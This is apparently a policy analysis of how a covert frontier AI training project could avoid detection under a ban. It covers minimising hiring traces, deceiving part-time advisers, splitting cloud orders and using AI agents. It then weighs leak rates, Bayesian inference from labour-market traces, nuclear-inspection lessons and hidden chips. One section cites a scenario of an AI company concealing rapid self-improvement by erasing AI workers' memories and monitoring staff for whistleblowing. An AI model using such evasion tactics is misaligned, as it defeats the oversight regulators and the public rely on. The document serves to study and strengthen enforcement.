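Travel limits keep engineers away from foreign colleagues who might ask awkward questions, but when an engineer who used to speak at conferences abroad stops coming, her friends notice. How much her absence reveals depends on how many other engineers are restricted. Suppose a covert project has 30 members. If the state restricts only those 30, anyone who learns which engineers cannot travel has a complete list of the team. If it restricts 3,000 AI engineers, only one in 100 belongs to the project, so an absence is weak evidence of membership.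 The wider rule hides the team better, but it cuts thousands of other engineers off from foreign research and makes some of them want to emigrate.

Finally, a state can protect engineers from the consequences of being caught. In 2019, ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer it accused of stealing trade secrets. He declared bankruptcy and, according to court documents cited by Reuters, continues to work in Beijing with the Chinese government's support. Ding, by contrast, lived in California, and the FBI reached him a day before he would have been in Beijing.

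A criminal group can offer no such protection and has no experienced staff to reassign. It could set up a front company, but engineers who joined would soon ask about the owners and the chips. It might do better to hire an engineer who kept her lawful job and believed she was advising an ordinary start-up. She would need no false papers or explanation for leaving, and the group would have to deceive her about only a few hours of work a week.

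## Training with fewer experienced people

A part-time adviser would be enough only if the rest of the team could do almost everything without her. The fewer experienced engineers a covert project has to hire, the fewer traces it leaves. If one person in five accepts an offer, hiring three people leads to 12 refusals and hiring fifty leads to 200. The minimum number it needs depends mainly on whether it wants to copy a model that others trained years ago or build a better one than anybody has.

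### Five to ten people to retrain GPT-4

In April 2025 OpenAI published a conversation between Altman and three of the people who built GPT-4.5, then its largest model. GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds of people and almost all of the company's effort, according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-generated notes with quotations. But Altman also asked how few people could retrain GPT-4, which was then two years old. Alex Paino, who worked on pre-training, said it would "probably" take five to ten.

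This was an offhand estimate that assumed favorable conditions. Paino could pick the best of OpenAI's staff, and they would have its current software, data and clusters, which hundreds of other people had built. They would also be training a model whose design and problems the company already knew.

Paino's estimate therefore fits an established AI company better than any other kind of violator. Such a company could move five to ten employees to a hidden project and give them everything he assumed was already in place. A rich individual starting from nothing would first have to build or buy it.

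### What went wrong with GPT-4.5

The team began preparing for GPT-4.5 about a year before training started and did several very large trial runs, but it still began the real run with unsolved problems. The new hardware failed often at first, and the failure rate dropped only as the engineers came to understand the machines. They also had to change GPT-4's software to spread the job over several clusters, because no single cluster had enough chips.

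One fault made the job crash about once in every hundred or thousand steps, which was rare enough to ignore. The team was also chasing several other bugs that seemed unrelated, and its members voted on the most likely cause. The true cause, a bug in a simple summation function in PyTorch, got the fewest votes. PyTorch is an open-source library that AI developers use widely, but OpenAI's program used a part of the function that most programs never reach. When an engineer fixed the function, the other bugs disappeared too.

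The vote is a reason not to overrate experience, since some of the world's most experienced engineers guessed wrong. An engineer found the bug by reading through the code, and a patient newcomer might have done the same. But experience probably helped the team decide what to investigate. The team refused to ignore a rare crash, and it also had to recognise false alarms, since by one member's estimate about half of the worrying signs were harmless. A team without this experience could easily stop a healthy run or let a damaged one continue for weeks.

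### Published recipes and open code

A new project can get much of what it needs from published work. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by engineers at DeepSeek, describes how the company trained a leading model on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts the whole training at 2.788 million chip-hours, compared with 30.84 million for a Llama 3.1 model that performed about as well or worse. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, but if the figures are right, the run would have taken about eight weeks.

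An efficient recipe also reduces the need for experienced engineers, because it can run on a smaller cluster, which breaks down less often. Meta's engineers expected a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 2,048 would fail about every 15 hours, or roughly 90 times in eight weeks. If each recovery took ten minutes, the old method of stopping and restarting the whole run would waste only about 1 per cent of the time, so the project would not need the redesigned software that Meta needed.

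Silent data corruption would be less of a problem too. Meta traced its numerical faults to about one server in 570. If that rate is typical, a cluster of 2,048 chips (256 servers) has about a 36 per cent chance of containing at least one such server. The team might finish the run without encountering this fault, which is the hardest to diagnose, but it might not recognise the fault if it did occur.

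However, recipes leave out a lot. Papers mostly describe what worked, not the alternatives the developers tried and rejected. Developers rarely publish the exact training text, so the project would have to collect and clean its own. It would also have to adjust the software to its own machines, as the engineers in Lablup's account did. Open code can also contain faults that nobody has noticed, as OpenAI found with PyTorch.

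### Graduates who learn on the job

A project with enough time could train its own engineers, as the Shenzhen EUV laboratory reportedly did with about 100 recent graduates. DeepSeek is known for hiring new graduates of Chinese universities, and its success suggests that able graduates can learn this work. But the company had trained other models before DeepSeek-V3, so its staff were no longer beginners by then.

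Graduates could start with a few dozen chips and move to larger clusters as they improved. They would soon learn to recognise the common problems, but rare ones would take longer, since a practice cluster of 512 chips would have only about an 11 per cent chance of containing one of the bad servers just described. The graduates would therefore meet some faults for the first time during the main training run, and would need either an experienced adviser or enough extra time to work out how to fix them.

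New graduates have few friends at the leading laboratories, so if a secret project hires them, the news is less likely to reach people in San Francisco. Their professors and classmates will still ask where they have gone, but large employers hire many graduates every year and few people expect a 23-year-old to have a public career. The main disadvantage of hiring graduates is delay, because a company or state that wants a model within a year cannot spend two years teaching people to train one.

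### Renting a cluster that somebody else runs

A cloud provider can supply chips that its engineers have already connected and tested, and it can replace servers that fail. A project that rents them could avoid recruiting most of the cluster and network engineers it would otherwise need. The provider's staff may also have seen more kinds of hardware failure than any one customer.

The customer still has to decide how to divide the model among the chips and work out why the loss has jumped. The boundary between the customer's work and the provider's is also unclear. In Lablup's case, five organisations had to share their monitoring data to find one storage problem. A covert project that asked its provider for this kind of help would have to let outsiders see how its job was running, and they could probably tell that it was training a large model.

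Renting therefore lets the project rely on people who already work for somebody else, instead of recruiting people to do the same work. None of them has to change jobs, so nobody can notice a strange offer or departure. But the provider knows how many chips the customer has rented, for how long, and who paid. If frontier training were illegal, governments would probably require providers to check for it. A project could split its order among several providers to make each one look small, but it would then have to train across several clusters, which was one of the things that made GPT-4.5 difficult to train.

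A state that owns a cloud company would avoid most of these problems. It could use the company's machines and engineers, and lie to the engineers about who the customer was.

### What AI companies report about their own agents

AI agents are models that can run programs and carry out multi-step tasks on their own. They might replace some experienced people without leaving a trace in the labour market, because nobody has to recruit an agent. The most detailed evidence about them is self-reported by the companies that sell them.

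Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its products and systems in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Research speed seems to have increased much less. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research.

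In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude did the kind of debugging that a covert project would find hard. A routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation, and in about two hours it found the setting responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days. The result is impressive, but Anthropic chose the example, and Claude could trigger the fault repeatedly. An agent would have far fewer chances to experiment with a fault that appears once every two weeks in a single enormous job.

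Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's cautions that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI work is risky.

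OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's researchers may also be relying less on colleagues for tacit knowledge. The same post reports that several teams used to hold sessions where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions, apparently because researchers were asking agents instead.

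The figures had improved by November. Between March and October, agents' estimated rate of success without help rose from 13 to 35 per cent on four-to-eight-hour tasks, and from 23 to 46 per cent on two-to-four-hour tasks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports. The rates also varied a good deal between jobs:

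| Work given to agents | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing software to serve finished models | 25% |

A covert project could use an agent to watch a run overnight instead of hiring several shifts of engineers. It would still need a person to start the run and to be on call for the roughly one in five monitoring tasks that the agent fails.

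Agents may be better at replacing junior staff than experienced ones. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. But Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather have the company's newest internal model than a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. The poll was small and concerned the company's own product. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

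### Independent tests of AI agents

Outside researchers have found that agents are good at engineering but poor at deciding what to do. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its running costs, and further credit for GPU experiments. The original authors then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

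The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers pointed out serious weaknesses, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. They also left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When the researchers repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it made nearly all the same mistakes.

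Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a very small sample and that the reviewers knew an AI had written the work. The results are also hard to apply to a covert project because the engineering was on a small scale. An agent that can set up an experiment on a few GPUs may not be able to keep thousands of them working together.

Two more recent tests support the same conclusion. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper the agents had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's improvement, although the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger experiment in which 35 laboratories let 936 agents do research for twelve weeks. The agents reliably found mistakes when they ran the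 code, but they produced few new ideas. People had chosen the agents' topics and budgets, and most of the experiments used models of at most 14 billion parameters.

The agents' judgement may be improving. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude what it would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the work had turned out, preferred Claude's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. The comparison favours Claude because Anthropic chose moments when people had done badly, but that choice doesn't explain the rise.

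AI may also be starting to contribute to new training ideas. According to Infobae, OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. One researcher said that the main idea was his own but had worked well only after the agent suggested a change.

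A covert project would also need access to these agents. The median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. Agents for ten people at that rate every day would cost about $9 million a year, which is little for a project that can afford thousands of chips. But the project would be sending details of an illegal training run to a company that could read them. Anthropic already checks every action its own research agents take, and an authority might require similar checks on customers. If the project could find a good enough downloadable model, it could instead run that on its own chips, where nobody else would see its work. Scher notes that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers.

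### How much research needs thousands of chips

A project can copy an older model without any new ideas, but to surpass that model, its staff must find improvements and decide which ones to trust.

New ideas can take little computing power to develop. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher's remark that about half of such innovations took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents is based on this study. The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, came from experiments on a single machine with eight older chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. A few researchers could do work on this scale in an ordinary office.

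Barnett points out that these figures come from published papers, which leave out failed experiments and often later large-scale tests. The hardware used was also roughly doubling each year. If that continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a reason small experiments can mislead. They measured how much less computing a new method needs to match the performance of an old one. Most of the changes they tested gave small savings that stayed about the same at every size. But the transformer needed about an eighth as much computing as the LSTM, the older design it replaced, to reach a modest level of performance, and only about a twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher one.

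The other large gain came from a better rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training text. The earlier rule, published in 2020, was wrong partly because researchers had derived it from small models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer and the corrected rule together account for 88 per cent of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. They extrapolated this figure from models of no more than 29 million parameters, so the exact share is uncertain.

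The two studies agree that the transformer took little compute to invent and became more valuable as models grew. Even a small experiment would have shown its inventors that it was better than the LSTM. The greater danger for a small team is an idea that looks good on eight chips and fails on 8,000. Anthropic's agents had this problem when they researched whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers, but their method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

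A covert project with fewer chips can test fewer ideas at full size, so it has a greater need for researchers who have seen similar ideas tested at a leading laboratory. Limits on chips might therefore force the project to approach more of these researchers or offer them more money.

### Copying an older model

Three to ten experienced people would probably be enough for a project to match a model two or three years old. The team would need at least one person each for cluster engineering, distributed software and numerical debugging, and perhaps a few more so that the run could continue if someone fell ill. Graduates and agents could do much of the remaining work. The range of three to ten is a judgement based on the evidence above, and nobody has tested it. It is similar to Paino's estimate, but a new project would lack OpenAI's software and would need longer to prepare.

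The project could also make up for inexperience by tolerating wasted computing time. If only 44 per cent of its cluster's time went on useful training, as Meta expected with its old method on 100,000 GPUs, the run would take a little over twice as long as one with no lost time. Unlike a developer competing to release a product, a covert project with no competitors might accept that delay, although every extra month would give somebody another chance to notice it.

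Waiting also makes the task easier. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls to about a third each year, so matching a two-year-old model would take about a ninth of the original computing. But Gundlach and colleagues find that progress has been far slower for small training runs than such averages suggest, so a project with few chips could not count on the full reduction.

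### Going beyond the frontier

Advancing the frontier still appears to take many more experienced people. GPT-4.5 needed hundreds, and much of their work was on problems nobody had met before. There is no recipe for such problems, graduates cannot practise on them, and agents have so far been weakest at the judgement they require. Even Mirendil, whose agents build models, says that a researcher directed the work and assessed the results (EconoTimes, *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training*, 2026).

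An established developer already employs enough experienced people. Anyone else would have to recruit at least dozens, unless AI agents improve enough to take over most of the research. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, a covert project with access to something similar might need few experienced people even at the frontier, though it would need more chips to run the agents.

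A ban on frontier training would gradually make it easier for a covert project to match the best lawful model, because that model would be getting older. If lawful developers stopped in 2027, a covert project in 2030 could catch up by reproducing a three-year-old model. The people who built that model might never have published how they trained it, but many of them would be looking for other work, and each could tell the project which ideas had worked. The project would need to hire fewer of them as the ban went on.

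## How likely the traces are to expose a secret project

A project that needs only a handful of experienced engineers leaves few traces, but someone who knows about it may still talk, or an outsider may infer that it exists from departures, pay offers and job advertisements. Inference is usually much harder, because an analyst has to distinguish the project's hiring from hundreds of ordinary hiring drives, while a leak takes only one person.

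### The chance that somebody talks

The leak rate, p, is the chance that one person who knows a secret exposes it in one year, on purpose or by accident. If p is 1 per cent, she has a 99 per cent chance of keeping the secret for a year. For N people to keep it for t years, nobody can slip in any of the N × t person-years, so the chance of exposure is

1 − (1 − p)^(N × t).

Over two years, this gives:

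| Leak rate per person per year | 10 people know | 100 people know |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004% | 0.008% | 0.08% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% |
| 1% | 18% | 87% |

The lowest rate comes from a published estimate, and the other two are invented. A secret known to 100 people almost certainly won't leak at the lowest rate but probably will at the highest, so the formula is of little use without some idea of p.

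### An estimate from three scandals

The published estimate comes from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016). Grimes wanted to show that enormous hoaxes, such as a faked moon landing, could not stay secret for long, and he based his estimate on three real secrets that insiders had exposed. Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. Frederic Whitehurst revealed that the FBI's forensic laboratory was relying on worthless tests.

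For each case, Grimes took the largest number of people who might have known and the longest time the secret could be said to have lasted. He then assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out, and calculated the implied leak rate.

| Secret | People who might have known | Years until exposure | Implied leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
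| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.025% |

These rates are deliberately low because Grimes used high estimates of how many people knew each secret. The 30,000 people in the first row are the NSA's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about PRISM. The 6,700 in the second are the modern officer corps of the whole US Public Health Service, although the study belonged mainly to its much smaller venereal disease division. High estimates make people look better at keeping secrets, so if huge hoaxes would fail even at these rates, his argument holds.

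A low estimate of the leak rate is much less helpful for judging a small project. By Grimes's calculation, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with only a 5 per cent chance of exposure, which would make almost any covert training effort safe from leaks, but the estimate is this low because it counts thousands of people who had nothing to leak. In the FBI case, 28 analysts worked on the hair comparisons at the centre of the scandal. If only those 28 had known, the same method would give a leak rate of about 0.44 per cent, and a secret shared by 100 people would have a 58 per cent chance of exposure within two years.

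The estimate may also be too high, because Grimes could use only secrets that had come out. Including secrets that nobody has exposed would lower the average, but nobody can count them. Grimes acknowledges this but thinks his generous headcounts more than make up for it. That is plausible for PRISM and Tuskegee, though there is no way to check.

### Errors and objections

Grimes's formula differs slightly from the one above. He calculates the chance that at least one person leaks in a year, 1 − (1 − p)^N, and treats it as the average number of leaks per year. The two formulas agree closely when leaks are rare. But for 100 people over two years at a leak rate of 1 per cent a year, his gives a 72 per cent chance of a leak instead of 87. His average can never exceed one leak a year, however many people know, so a hoax with a billion participants would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving its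 first year in his model.

The paper also contained a plain mistake about groups that shrink as their members die. In one example, the chance that the secret had come out rose to 12 per cent after 14 years and then began to fall. Three days after publication, a reader pointed out on the journal's website that the chance that a secret has already come out can never fall (nmrqip, 2016, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*). Grimes had treated the group as if it had always been as small as it was at the end of the period.

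Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk year by year. In the same example, the new formula gives a risk of about 20 per cent after 14 years, and the risk keeps rising after that. The results for groups of constant size did not change. The group that knows about a covert project would probably grow, because engineers who resign still know the secret and their replacements learn it too.

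Other readers objected to the data. Martin Robbins wrote in the same discussion that nobody could derive a general leak rate from three cases when one was more than 50 times the others. Richard Tol thought there were too few observations to support any conclusion. The journal's handling editor, Chris Bauch, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. Bauch's reply reasonably defends the argument about hoaxes, but it doesn't help anyone estimate the leak rate of a small, secretive team. The evidence has not grown since. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, applied the 2016 rate to supposed plots about the pandemic without re-estimating it.

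### Why searching raises the leak rate

Grimes's three secrets came out even though almost no outsiders were looking for them. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. If he could have written to an outside inspector responsible for the laboratory, the scandal might have broken years earlier. A government that searches for covert AI projects can give insiders an outside contact to report to. It can also interview engineers, some of whom would never volunteer information but would unintentionally reveal it when asked a direct question. Protection and rewards would make others more willing to come forward.

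A higher leak rate can make up for a project's small size. Ten people with a leak rate of 1 per cent are about as likely to expose a secret as 100 people with a rate of 0.1 per cent. If AI agents let a project cut its staff to a tenth, an authority would have to make each remaining person about ten times as likely to talk to keep the same chance of exposure. A ten-person project would need a leak rate of about 3.4 per cent to have an even chance of being exposed within two years.

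The project would also try to lower the leak rate, perhaps by choosing people with strong loyalties, watching them closely and threatening them. It could also reduce the number who know anything worth leaking. Suppose 100 people work on a training run but 95 of them believe the regulator has approved it. If each of the other five has a leak rate of 1 per cent, the chance that at least one of them exposes the project within two years is just under 10 per cent, compared with 87 per cent if all 100 knew. But the 95 have no reason to be discreet, so one of them may mention the run to a friend who knows the regulator never approved it.

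AI workers could further reduce the number of people a secret project needs. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers whether an AI company could hide a period in which its own systems were rapidly improving AI. It suggests a very small team of scientists might direct thousands of AI workers, whose memories the company could erase and whose every action it could record. The company could move its junior researchers to other work instead of dismissing them, to avoid a noticeable wave of departures. It could also use AI to monitor its remaining employees' computers for attempts to blow the whistle. The post's author thinks such a secret is somewhat unlikely but plausible.

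### Whether anybody believes the leak

The formula assumes that a single leak is enough, but people may not believe the leak. The same post describes a hypothetical researcher who announces online that her company's AI has begun to improve itself very quickly. Many readers would take this for the usual hype. A commenter suggested that the company might spread false leaks in advance, so that people would be tired of such claims by the time a true one appeared. Another thought that a whistleblower would need proof, such as internal messages or records of what the AI had done. The author later became slightly more optimistic that an insider could make a credible claim.

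Disbelief works like a lower leak rate. If 100 people each have a 1 per cent chance of talking in a year, but listeners believe only one leak in five, the chance of exposure within two years falls from 87 to about 33 per cent. (The one in five is invented.)

A ban would make some leaks much easier to check. A whistleblower who wants to convince the public that an AI is dangerous has to show what it can do. If frontier training is illegal, she may only need to tell an inspector which building contains the chips. The inspector would then need the legal power to enter the building and, if it is in another country, diplomacy to get access.

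Leaks may also come too late. The secrets Grimes studied lasted between six and 25 years, but a training run may take only a few months. At a leak rate of 1 per cent per person per year, a project with 100 people has about a 40 per cent chance of being exposed within six months, and a project with ten people has about a 5 per cent chance. A confession a year after the run would still help investigators find the model and punish those responsible, but the developers would already have the trained model.

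### What an analyst can infer from one trace

When nobody talks, an analyst has to rely on traces that also have innocent explanations. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, shows how much one of these traces should change her mind. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

Suppose an analyst is looking at a start-up that says little about its work. Before seeing any evidence, she thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that it is running a covert training effort. She then learns that several cluster engineers left other companies at about the same time and seem to have joined it. She would expect to see this pattern in 50 per cent of covert cases and 20 per cent of innocent ones. The 20 per cent is the base rate, meaning how often the trace appears when there is no covert project.

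Of 1,000 start-ups like this one, 20 would be covert, and ten of those would show the cluster. Of the other 980, 196 would show it too. The analyst would therefore find the cluster at 206 start-ups, so the chance that hers is covert is 10 in 206, or about 5 per cent.

The trace has more than doubled her suspicion, but the company is still probably an ordinary one. A 5 per cent chance of a secret project may justify a telephone call or a look at the company's electricity contract, but not a raid, and certainly not a public accusation against another country.

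Her answer depends heavily on how often innocent start-ups show such a cluster, which nobody knows well because the leading laboratories don't seem to publish their turnover. Finding a cluster would raise her estimate from 2 to only 2.5 per cent if 40 per cent of innocent start-ups showed one, but to 17 per cent if 5 per cent did. Better statistics on ordinary departures might therefore be as useful to her as more information about suspicious ones.

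Finding no cluster would lower her estimate only a little, from 2 per cent to about 1.3 per cent, because half of covert projects would show no cluster either.

### Adding more traces

It is easier to combine several traces by using odds. A 2 per cent chance is the same as odds of 2 to 98, or about 0.0204. The likelihood ratio of a trace is how many times more probable it is if a covert project exists than if none does. For the departures, it is 50 divided by 20, or 2.5. Each independent trace multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, so three traces as strong as the departures give

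0.0204 × 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 ≈ 0.32,

which is a chance of about 24 per cent. With four such traces it would be 44 per cent, and with five, 67 per cent.

One strong trace can raise the estimated chance of a secret project more than several weak ones. Suppose an engineer reports that the start-up offered her a job on a very large cluster and asked her to conceal it. If the analyst would expect such a report in 30 per cent of covert cases and 0.5 per cent of innocent ones, its likelihood ratio is 60. The report would raise the chance from 2 to 55 per cent, and the departures would then raise it to 75 per cent.

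The starting estimate still matters. If the analyst had begun with a 0.1 per cent chance instead of 2 per cent, the three weak traces would have brought her only to 1.5 per cent. A search through every young AI company would start from a very low figure like this, because nearly all of them are innocent. A tip about one company would let her start from a much higher figure.

### Traces that share a cause

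The figure of 24 per cent is right only if the three traces are independent. This means that among innocent start-ups, and likewise among covert ones, those that show one trace are no more likely than the rest to show another. Traces from the labour market will often not be independent, because one innocent event can cause all three. When a lawful start-up raises a lot of money and begins hiring, engineers leave their old jobs, rivals hear about high offers, and advertisements appear for data-centre staff.

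If the three traces always appear together, she learns no more from seeing all of them than from seeing one, and the chance stays at 5 per cent. Suppose instead that, after seeing the departures, she expects each of the other two traces in 80 per cent of covert cases and 70 per cent of innocent ones. Each of those two then multiplies the odds by only 1.14, and the chance after seeing all three is about 6 per cent. An analyst who treated the traces as independent would estimate a chance four times as high.

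To make real progress, an investigator needs evidence that a hiring drive would not explain. The better evidence would be signs of concealment, such as a false address, an engineer who has lied to her family about her employer, or chips not recorded in the company's accounts, because lawful companies have much less reason than covert projects to lie about their clusters. A satellite image of a new cooling plant would be weaker evidence, since a lawful company that hires cluster engineers may well build a data centre too.

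### The nuclear inspectors' record

Governments have far more experience of searching for secret nuclear programmes than for secret AI projects. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, almost every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to build them and to declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks the declarations. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how well this has worked.

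The original nuclear inspections repeatedly missed secret facilities because the system concentrated on the sites that governments had declared. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite the inspections. The other programmes that ran these facilities also ended or became known before they produced a weapon. After Iraq, governments greatly strengthened the system, and many countries accepted agreements that make it much easier for inspectors to visit a suspect site. Baker found no known major failure of the stronger system.

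That record is encouraging, but it includes at most a few known attempts to cheat under the strongest arrangements, so the inspectors have had few chances to fail. It also leaves out any violation that is still secret, and Grimes's leak rates have the same problem.

Inspectors usually start with tips from national intelligence agencies, which have spies and satellites. They combine these tips with their own more limited information to choose a site to investigate. In Bayesian terms, a good tip raises the prior odds that a site is hiding a secret project. The agencies keep many of their sources secret, so outsiders cannot tell how often a scientist's strange career move first attracted the agencies' attention.

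The nuclear inspection system was also built around materials rather than people. The hardest part of making a nuclear weapon is producing weapons-grade uranium or plutonium. Both are rare and give off radiation, so inspectors can measure them. The closest equivalent in AI is chips. Engineers may be just as scarce, but they are much harder to measure, and the nuclear record provides no evidence that inspectors could find a secret programme mainly by watching who changes jobs.

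The record probably also makes detection look easier than it would be for a training project. A country usually needs years to produce enough material for a weapon, which gives intelligence agencies years to find the programme. A covert training effort might be over much sooner.

### Hidden chips

Chip smuggling is a more recent test of how much outsiders can see. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had violated American export controls to take between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China, with a median estimate of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations cover nearly 300,000 of them. This public evidence covers a little under half of the smuggled computing power if the median is right, and less than a fifth if the highest figure is right.

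Even the lower share may overstate investigators' chances of finding a single covert project. Smuggling on this scale involves many sellers, shippers and buyers, any of whom may be caught, and public evidence often appears after the chips have arrived. On the median estimate, the chips that nobody has publicly traced could fill 36 clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents each. Most of these chips presumably do ordinary commercial work, and a covert project would need only a small part of them.

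The most detailed estimates of how much computing power a country could hide under a treaty come from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. Its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes the United States and China agreeing to monitor each other's AI chips and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, summarises its reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators could trace most of the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. The forecasters estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Alexander then assumes the worst case, in which China has hidden the other 1.5 per cent and is using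 them to train a dangerous military AI.

The forecasters are 80 per cent confident that, if China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. In one branch of the scenario, a hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has some 200 million, or a quarter of 1 per cent.

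A quarter of 1 per cent is 500,000 H100-equivalents, enough to fill 50 data centres of the smallest size that satellites can find. It is also more than 200 times the number of chips that DeepSeek reported using for DeepSeek-V3. A project with that much hardware could easily copy an old model, but the forecasters are worried about a hidden project overtaking the monitored ones. They expect this to be slow because the hidden project's rivals would have hundreds of times as much computing power. Alexander reports their estimate that gaining a decisive advantage would take more than a decade.

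The forecasters are very confident that no covert project in their scenario would still be hidden by 2040, because they expect better technology by then, such as improved lie detectors. Even without it, they think investigators would very likely find a project of this size, but they are less sure. Team members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and they say they remain substantially uncertain and would like others to improve the analysis.

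If a hidden project needed ten years, leaks would threaten it much more than they would a short training run. If 100 people know about a project and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it each year, the chance of exposure is 18 per cent after two years and 63 per cent after ten. A project with 50 data centres would probably need more people, and if 500 knew, the chance over ten years would be more than 99 per cent. With only ten people, it would be about 10 per cent. At Grimes's lowest leak rate, the chance would be 2 per cent over ten years with 500 people.

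The project might take less than ten years. Alexander warns that chips and training methods improve every year, so a model that needs an enormous data centre today might eventually need only the hardware of a university laboratory. A reader of the scenario's announcement objected that researchers might find a far more efficient method much sooner, and then limits on large data centres would not be enough. Either development would shorten the time in which somebody might talk and reduce the number of people who knew about the project.

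## Using the talent market to enforce an agreement

An authority cannot stop training methods from improving, but it can make people more likely to report a covert project, and it can remove some of the innocent explanations for the project's hiring. Scher lists 28 ways to check whether countries are obeying limits on AI research, eight of them aimed at covert projects. By his informal weighing of costs and benefits, whistleblowers rank first among the eight and sting operations last.

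The measures discussed below strengthen different links in the chain from a vacancy to a detection:

| Measure | What it makes more likely | How a project might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| False recruiters | engineers refuse real offers and report them | recruit only through trusted friends |
| Payments to former frontier engineers | engineers refuse real offers | pay more, or hire believers |
| Financial intelligence | a bank notices strange pay | use front companies |
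| A record of where experienced people work | somebody notices a departure | use part-time advisers or existing staff |
| Rewards, protection and asylum | an insider talks on purpose | keep the team small and loyal |
| Interviews | an insider gives the secret away by mistake | rehearse the answers |
| Confidential registration of lawful start-ups | an analyst picks out the right company | register under a false description |

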